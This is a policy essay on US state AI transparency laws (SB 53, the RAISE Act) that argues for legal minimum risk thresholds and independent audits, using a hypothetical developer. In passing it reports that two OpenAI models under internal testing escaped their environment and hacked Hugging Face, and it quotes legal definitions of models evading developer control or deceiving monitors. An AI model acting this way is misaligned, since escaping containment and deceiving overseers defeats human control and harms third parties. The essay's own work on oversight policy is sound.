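# Minimum Risk Thresholds and Third-Party Assessments as Additions to AI Transparency Laws

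## What the transparency laws require of AI developers

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York followed in December, and Illinois has since passed a third. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The drawback is that the laws mostly do not set how safe a model has to be, and in California and New York nobody outside the company has to check what it publishes. The policy researcher Miles Brundage and others would add a minimum safety standard set by law and an independent assessment of the developer's claims. The effect of either addition depends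 on what the laws already require of developers.

A developer trains a modern AI model by running data through a program and adjusting millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the output is useful. A foundation model is one trained on a broad range of data and adaptable to many tasks. The state laws call a foundation model a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations.

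The main requirements of these laws concern two documents. A safety framework, which California calls a "frontier AI framework," is a company's standing account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. A transparency report covers a single model. The developer publishes it when releasing the model, often as part of a longer technical document called a system card. A large developer's report summarizes the results of its risk assessments.

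The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, or slower harms that people often associate with AI, such as lost jobs or biased decisions.

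### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026. An imaginary company, Larch, can illustrate what the law requires in practice.

Larch first has to find out whether the act covers it. Suppose its original training run took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the act's threshold. Larch then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and reward. Both count toward the total, so Larch now has a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26. (If Larch had intended from the start to cross the threshold, it would have been a "frontier developer" from the first day of training.) Larch and its affiliates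 also took in $600 million last year, which is above the $500 million at which a company becomes a "large frontier developer" and takes on heavier duties. A start-up with the same model and $400 million in revenue would not need a framework, but it would have to issue a basic report on release and report serious incidents, and it could not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish certain whistleblowers.

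Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a given model or company falls under them. Developers currently calculate this themselves.

As a large developer, Larch must next "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how Larch "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, the security of its weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The act does not define a good approach. Larch might write that it will add safeguards once a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent. Another company might wait until a model can guide someone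 with no training at all, and both frameworks would satisfy the act.

The debate over these laws uses "threshold" in three senses. The 10^26 operations and the $500 million are *coverage thresholds*, which determine the models and companies the law applies to, whether or not the models are dangerous. Larch's rule about the chemistry graduate is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. SB 53 requires developers to describe their capability thresholds but lets them choose the levels. A *minimum risk threshold* would be a limit on the risk itself, or a minimum level of safety, that the law sets and the developer may not relax. For example, a hypothetical statute might forbid the release of any model whose yearly chance of causing a fifty-death incident exceeds one in a million.

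SB 53 contains no minimum risk threshold. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion only define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and nothing in the act limits how probable that harm may be. Larch could estimate the chance at one in ten thousand or one in ten, release the model, and comply with SB 53 in either case, provided it followed its own framework and described the risk honestly. The act expressly leaves existing duties under other law in place. The legislature seems to have known that the act sets no limit on risk, since its findings declare an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The act does not make that care a general duty. The first decision the law leaves to Larch is therefore how much risk is acceptable.

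Once the framework exists, it binds Larch, unlike the voluntary frameworks that the leading companies published before the act. Failing to comply with it is a violation for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But Larch may rewrite the framework. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so on a plain reading it could loosen a capability threshold and justify the change weeks later. The act gives the state no power to reject the justification.

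Larch must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Larch may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full text for five years.

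The clause about evaluators is one of only two places where SB 53 deals with outside assessment of a model. The other requires the developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Neither clause obliges Larch to use a third party, so who checks its work, if anyone, is the second decision the law leaves to Larch. If Larch tests the model entirely in-house, it can state in its report that no third-party evaluators took part and still comply. If it does bring in an evaluator, the act sets no terms for how independent the evaluator must be, how much of the model the evaluator can see, or whether the findings appear in the evaluator's own words.

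SB 53 has California's Office of Emergency Services collect summaries and review incident reports, and it lets the Attorney General sue, but it gives neither a specific power to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, which is a generous account of the government's powers. The same report says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

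Larch's duties also cover its internal use of models. Companies often use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and the transparency report does not cover that period because the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, Larch must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that Larch specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

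Larch must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

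In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. An intrusion that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage meets no part of the law's definition, except possibly the one about deception. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. California does not appear to have done so. In November, Ziosi and co-authors still listed sufficient reporting of serious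 incidents among the things the state would need to secure.

If nobody outside has to check Larch's documents, their accuracy depends on the people inside and on the penalty for lying. The act's whistleblower chapter, included in the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects a "covered employee" who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. But a covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a small group at most companies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments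 for narrowing eligibility. The criticism is partly fair. Older California law still protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53. But because SB 53 sets no limit on risk, a grave danger may well break no rule, and the new chapter does not protect an ordinary engineer who reports such a danger.

The ban on false statements covers anything materially false or misleading that Larch says about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban therefore applies to a company that hides a bad test result, but not to one that runs a weak test, reasonably believes the reassuring result, and reports it accurately.

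### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*). An earlier draft had also required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the vote (MultiState, *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed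 on March 27, 2026, replaced the original article with a text modeled closely on SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The final text published by the New York State Senate repeats almost word for word California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
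|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
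| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the law |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | None |
| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they were involved | The same |
| Legal limit on risk | None | None |

New York's shorter deadline will make less difference than it seems to, because the state copied California's narrow definition of an incident. A developer would probably not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face under New York's 72-hour rule, just as California's 15-day rule did not require it. Legislators also removed the bill's whistleblower chapter before the 2025 vote. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said existing labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

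The larger novelty is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will have its own staff and powers and will administer the law from within the state's Department of Financial Services. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. This resembles a license, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and filing it does not depend on the model being safe. DIGIT may also write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. That power concerns information and probably does not let DIGIT cap risk.

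According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state research center at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. But the act does not require Larch to give the center access to a model, so the extent of its evaluations will depend on what developers agree to or on rules that DIGIT has not yet written.

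Congress could still override much of what the state laws require. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that no federal statute had done so. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors now wants to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

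In May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced a bill that would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to verify that it had followed its own framework (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill was still in committee in late July, when a companion bill appeared in the Assembly. Illinois has already gone further, with a law that requires independent audits from the start of 2027.

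## The case for adding a minimum standard and an outside check

People can want more than SB 53 requires without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. Their argument starts with incentives: a company selling a product should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. Miles Brundage came to this view from inside the industry. He worked at OpenAI for seven years, partly advising it on how to prepare for AI with human-like general ability, and left in October 2024. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the companies "kind of write their own rules" and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers.

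### Why disclosure cannot show that a model is safe

A developer that finds its model dangerous has to add safeguards that some paying customers will dislike, or hold the model back while competitors release theirs. It therefore has a reason to understate the risk. At Larch, the imaginary developer, the staff choose which tests to run, how thoroughly to probe the model and how to interpret ambiguous results. If each choice slightly favors releasing on schedule, the published summary can be too optimistic even if the staff report their results honestly.

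The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, made up of experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice on AI law, compared the problem to tobacco in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group warned that "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence" and concluded that independent verification was necessary. The comparison fits only part of the problem. Tobacco companies concealed what they had learned about cancer from their own research, whereas an AI developer may honestly not know how dangerous its model is. An outsider with access to the files could catch a concealed result, but an honest mistake is harder to catch because the outsider has to test better than the company, or at least differently.

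Developers sometimes publish unfavorable information about their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in a memo on SB 53 that several companies warned in 2025 of biological risks from their own models. But outsiders see only the warnings a company chooses to give, and they can't tell how many it withheld.

Requiring companies to publish more would not fully solve this. Brundage and more than 30 co-authors argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Suppose Larch reports that its model did poorly on a test about nerve agents. To judge that result, a reader would need the questions, the model's answers, the number of attempts, and whether Larch tested a version trained to refuse such requests. Larch has good reason not to publish the questions and answers,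 since they might help someone poison people. Even if Larch published them, few readers could tell a hard test from an easy one. An auditor bound to secrecy could see all of this information.

The third difficulty, raised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that SB 53 "lacks standards" for what companies must promise. The group says a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and that a company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new policy. The group adds that the act doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market. That is correct unless the developer's own framework promises to act.

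### Two tests of the claim about promises

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so it committed to telling the public about risk but gave up its firmest commitment to stop development.

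The rewrite is an imperfect test of SB 53, because Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and publishes a separate framework to comply with the act. But the act would not have prevented a similar change to that framework. The condition about competitors also helps to explain why a voluntary pledge is fragile. A company that pauses alone falls behind and may not make the world safer, because its rivals continue. A legal minimum that applies to every large developer would weaken that excuse. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a binding standard mainly on the grounds that developers cannot negotiate it down under competitive pressure. That is too confident, since companies also lobby legislatures, but changing a statute is slower and more public than changing a company policy.

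Also in February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cyberattack capability, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to keep a model at that level from acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

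Disclosure let The Midas Project compare two public documents and find an apparent conflict. Resolving it would take someone with the authority to decide what the framework meant, and probably someone who could examine the evidence about how long the model could work unaided. An auditor could have examined that evidence, but the framework would still have been ambiguous, because OpenAI wrote the rule the auditor would have been applying.

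### An unchecked limit and a checked promise

The lack of a legal standard and the lack of verification are separate gaps, and a law can close either one without the other. Suppose a statute caps the yearly chance of a fifty-death incident at one in a million but requires no outside check. Larch estimates the chance at one in two million and releases its model. Nobody else has seen the calculation, so the limit's effectiveness depends on Larch calculating the risk correctly and reporting it honestly.

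Suppose the statute requires an annual audit but sets no limit on risk. Larch's framework allows a release if the risk is below one in ten. The auditor spends a month inside the company, confirms that Larch estimated the risk at one in twelve and followed its procedures, and issues a clean report. The report is accurate even though the model is extremely dangerous. Senator Gounardes's bill in New York would create this kind of audit.

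People who see both gaps disagree about which matters more. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has since joined OpenAI, discussed them in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He considers the lack of standards arguably a strength, because nobody yet knows what the best standards are and engineers will probably find them before officials do. The lack of verification troubles him more. He compares it to requiring public companies such as Walmart to disclose their finances in a world without auditors, where nobody could confirm the income Walmart reported. The analogy supports an outside check, but it also depends on accounting rules that define income. Without those rules, an auditor could confirm only that Walmart had followed its own definition.

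Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to include both a minimum standard and an outside check. Its memo cited New York's RAISE Act as an example of a law with a standard, because the bill still banned unreasonably risky releases at the time. The 2026 amendments removed that ban. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would combine the two additions by having licensed outside organizations judge whether the largest developers' measures achieve "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

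### Brundage's position and AVERI's funding

Brundage has worked out the outside check in far more detail than the minimum standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that it makes no sense for companies to "check their own homework" even if AI turns out to be a normal technology like electricity. He notes that industries grew up to test electrical products and protect online card payments, and that the people who built them were not predicting catastrophe. He gave Kahn the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) cites a higher-stakes precedent, nuclear power, where regulators added inspections and verification to physical containment, and concludes that SB 53 is not enough.

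Brundage also tried to compare AI with other technologies by asking several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny each one receives. The scores suggested that scrutiny usually jumps after an accident that kills many people, or else rises slowly over decades, and that AI receives far less of it than technologies that could kill fewer people at once. Brundage cautioned against taking the details too seriously, and the scores are weak evidence because they come from chatbots and he has not published a rigorous version. The historical pattern is still plausible, since Kahn also observes that catastrophes or close calls often prompted standards and independent evaluations in industries from nuclear power to food safety.

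Brundage writes that competitors need to trust one another to follow "a common set of standards" so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners. He defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices "against relevant standards". Somebody has to supply those standards, and AVERI is working on standards for audits. But *The Launch of AVERI* does not propose a legal limit on risk, and Brundage doubts that government approval before release will often be the right approach for AI. A minimum risk threshold does not have to involve government approval, so it is compatible with his view.

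AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, toward a goal of $13 million to fund 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and Craig Falls. Current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies have also donated. So have two organizations with a stake in the outcome: Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer whose standards auditors could check. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free API credits for their models. Ball is one of its advisers. AVERI plans pilot audits but says it does not want to become an audit firm, so it has less to gain commercially than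 some of its backers. Its arguments are public and can be judged apart from who paid for them, but some of the money came from the prospective audit industry.

### Whether the science can support a standard

Many people who accept that disclosure has limits still oppose a legal standard because they doubt that anyone knows how to write one. Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Researchers who study the tests have doubts too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, told NPR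 that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

There is also no agreement on the right level. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts and ran a public consultation in 2024 because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how governments should set them. A legislature that picked a number now could ban a safe model or, perhaps more likely, approve a dangerous one that passed an obsolete test.

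Immature science is a good reason not to write today's tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no standard at all, because a legislature can tell an agency to set a standard and revise it. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that federal agencies build minimum safety measures out of the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. Such a standard might require certain precautions without claiming to measure the probability of disaster. Immature science also undermines the current arrangement, because Larch's own judgment that the risk is acceptable deserves little confidence if nobody can measure the risk well.

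Officials may also restrict models when no standard exists. Ball described this happening in June 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. In his view, an officially voluntary federal testing program had become a licensing system. The Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of companies at the government's request. According to Ball, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, so the answer would be "no" until a standard existed. Four months earlier, he had opposed imposing safety standards because he doubted that policymakers could design them. In June he still doubted that the administration could write a good standard, but he was now describing the problems caused by not having one.

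The weakness of the tests affects auditors too, since they would use many of the same methods. But an auditor can do useful work without predicting how a model will behave in the world. It can confirm that Larch ran the tests it reported, ran them on the model it released, and included the worst result. These are factual questions that can be answered without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

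### Whether disclosure should come first

Another opposing argument is that legislators should let transparency laws run for some years before adding anything. Ziosi and co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the act's limited reach but adds that the law's value will depend on its execution and on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

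*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post from Redwood Research, also favors disclosure over a demand for proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The post predicts that developers will become unable to make a convincing safety case before the risk is high, and it suggests that outsiders save their loudest warnings for strong evidence of substantial danger. A law that required proof of safety could therefore stop development before the risk is high. The post still calls for third parties without conflicts of interest to be involved in the risk reports, so its argument is mainly about what standard to apply.

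A legislature that waits three years for evidence will get it from the developers, whose reports may be selective. The reports may also be hard to compare, because company frameworks differ in scope, method and terminology, as Tech Policy Press noted in *How to say no to the next AI release*. Some of the most informative events never enter the official record. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. Ziosi and co-authors themselves say that more should follow the act, and they call for a robust system of verification. The case for disclosure first is therefore a fair argument for postponing a minimum risk threshold, but it gives little reason to postpone an outside check, which would improve the evidence.

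The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the duties in OpenAI's proposed federal law form a sequence, with audits and comparable transparency reports depending on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. A legislature could start on those prerequisites without waiting for more disclosures.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom gave his own version of the argument from evidence in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties and outside audits on developers of the largest models. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict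 standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's first complaint, about the coverage threshold, also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also selects models by computing power. His complaint about strict standards is more relevant to a minimum risk threshold, and some critics shared it. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* calls the conduct rules in SB 1047 "vague and impossible to comply with". A legislature could address this objection by limiting the standard to catastrophic risks and saying clearly what a developer must do. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* offers another explanation for the veto, that Newsom gave in to industry pressure.

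After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report that called for independent verification. An earlier version of SB 53 followed that advice by requiring audits from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement shortly before the final votes. California therefore adopted the report's advice on disclosure but left out most of the verification it recommended.

### Costs, competition and false comfort

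Unlike a small rival, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, has warned of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI might support audits because it wants such a moat or because it has changed its mind about the danger.

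Legislators can exempt smaller firms. As amuse on X explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Large developers below that level would face an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. A company that spends $10 billion can afford an audit. The newsletter's stronger objection is that there could be too few verifiers. If only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage has much the same effect as a ban, and it hurts a growing company most because its money may run out while it waits. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market for verifiers every year, but although this would reveal a shortage, it would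 not fix it.

The objection that most troubles supporters of audits is that a bad audit may be worse than none. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares private verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl recounts how banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and, if one agency refused the top rating, went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty would come years later and would not threaten their survival, while refusing a client lost them business at once. AI developers would have similar leverage over auditors they choose and pay.

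An audit can also fail because it covers too little. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage shares part of this concern and does not want auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

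These failures are reasons to be strict about who chooses the auditor, what the auditor sees and who punishes careless work. They are weaker reasons to rely on disclosure, because a polished safety framework that nobody has checked can also create false comfort. A minimum standard would stop an auditor from approving a developer merely for keeping a weak promise, but the auditor would still be tempted to say that a paying client had met the standard. Even an honest negative finding would not be enough by itself. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If Larch could lawfully release its model after the auditor reported that it was too dangerous, the public would know about the danger but still be exposed to it.

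## Forms a minimum risk threshold can take in law

A law can block a model that an auditor finds too dangerous only if the law defines "too dangerous". Legislators could define it in at least five ways. They could cap the probability of a disaster, impose duties on developers whose models have a dangerous capability, prescribe safeguards, forbid unreasonable risk, or require each developer to set and justify its own limit.

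### A cap on the yearly probability of harm

The most direct clause might read: "A large frontier developer shall not release a frontier model if the yearly probability that its models will materially contribute to the deaths of 50 or more people in a single incident exceeds one in one million." Larch would have to list the ways its models could lead to such an incident, estimate the yearly probability of each, and show that the total does not exceed the limit.

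This clause treats an incident with 60 deaths like one with 60,000. A legislature could instead lower the permitted frequency as the number of deaths rises:

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

Here F(N) is the yearly frequency of incidents that kill N or more people, C sets the overall strictness, and a sets how quickly the limit tightens for larger incidents. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has proposed one point on such a curve. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* extends that point to other death tolls by assuming that a is 1, so C is 50/5,000, or 0.01. The limit for an accident that kills 1,000 or more would then be one in 100,000 a year. If a were 2 and the curve still passed through HSE's original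 point, the limit would be one in 2 million a year.

HSE derived its figure from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population just tolerable after improvements. The figure looks convenient for AI because California's definition of a catastrophe starts at about the same number of casualties, but HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and calls its figures guidelines. The later guidance, which HSE has since withdrawn, told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely "societal" risk, meaning the risk of many casualties at once. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion.

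American nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper (NRC, 1997) describes a proposed objective of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. It also acknowledges that staff had applied the commission's safety goals without stating how confident they were in the estimates. The NRC later told its staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The US aviation industry uses a much smaller number. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

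These industries could set numerical thresholds because they could measure their risks and compare them with risks elsewhere. Airlines log their flight-hours, engineers can test a part until it fails, and an accident at a chemical plant mostly harms people nearby. The NRC compared nuclear power with coal, and maritime regulators borrowed from aviation because it had good data. They still had to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. AI developers, by contrast, have little accident data, their products can cause harm anywhere in the world, and much of the risk depends on what malicious people decide to do.

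Larch could therefore meet a numerical cap without making its models safer. Suppose it estimates the risk of a biological attack by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, from having the idea to releasing the agent. If the staff halve each probability, the estimate falls by a factor of 32, although no single figure looks absurd. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor. This would make the estimate harder to manipulate, but it would not help if all five were too optimistic.

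Larch could also narrow the risk it counts. A limit on harm within 12 months would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to develop. If the limit applied to each model separately, Larch could release ten models that each just met it and create roughly ten times the permitted risk. Similarly, American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. A combined limit of 100 in a million later replaced them. The total hardly changed, but a legislature that copied the combined figure for each hazard would have more than tripled the permitted risk.

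A cap alone gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the limit. British law adds a duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million and mentioned 10 as a possible maximum ratio of cost to benefit. On those figures, an operator close to the risk limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure expected to save one life.

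Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A developer that crossed a threshold might have to notify a regulator, which could have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators. These requirements are weaker than the ban in the sample clause, but a bad estimate would do less damage because it could not by itself stop a safe model or clear a dangerous one.

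### A capability that triggers duties

They mainly recommend using the probability limit indirectly, to decide which capabilities should trigger duties. The developer or regulator first chooses an acceptable level of risk, then maps the routes from a capability to a harm, and finally works out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds that level. Suppose the limit for a biological catastrophe is one in 100,000 a year, and analysts think ten people a year would use the model to attempt one. The model can then add no more than one in a million to each person's chance of success. If the analysts expect a hundred attempts, the permitted increase falls to one in 10 million.

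The statute would contain only the result. It might read, "If a frontier model makes a person with a university degree in biology substantially more able to produce a mass-casualty weapon than that person would be without any AI model, the developer shall not release the model until the safeguards in Schedule A are in place." To show that its model was below this threshold, Larch could give some biology graduates the model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups did on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

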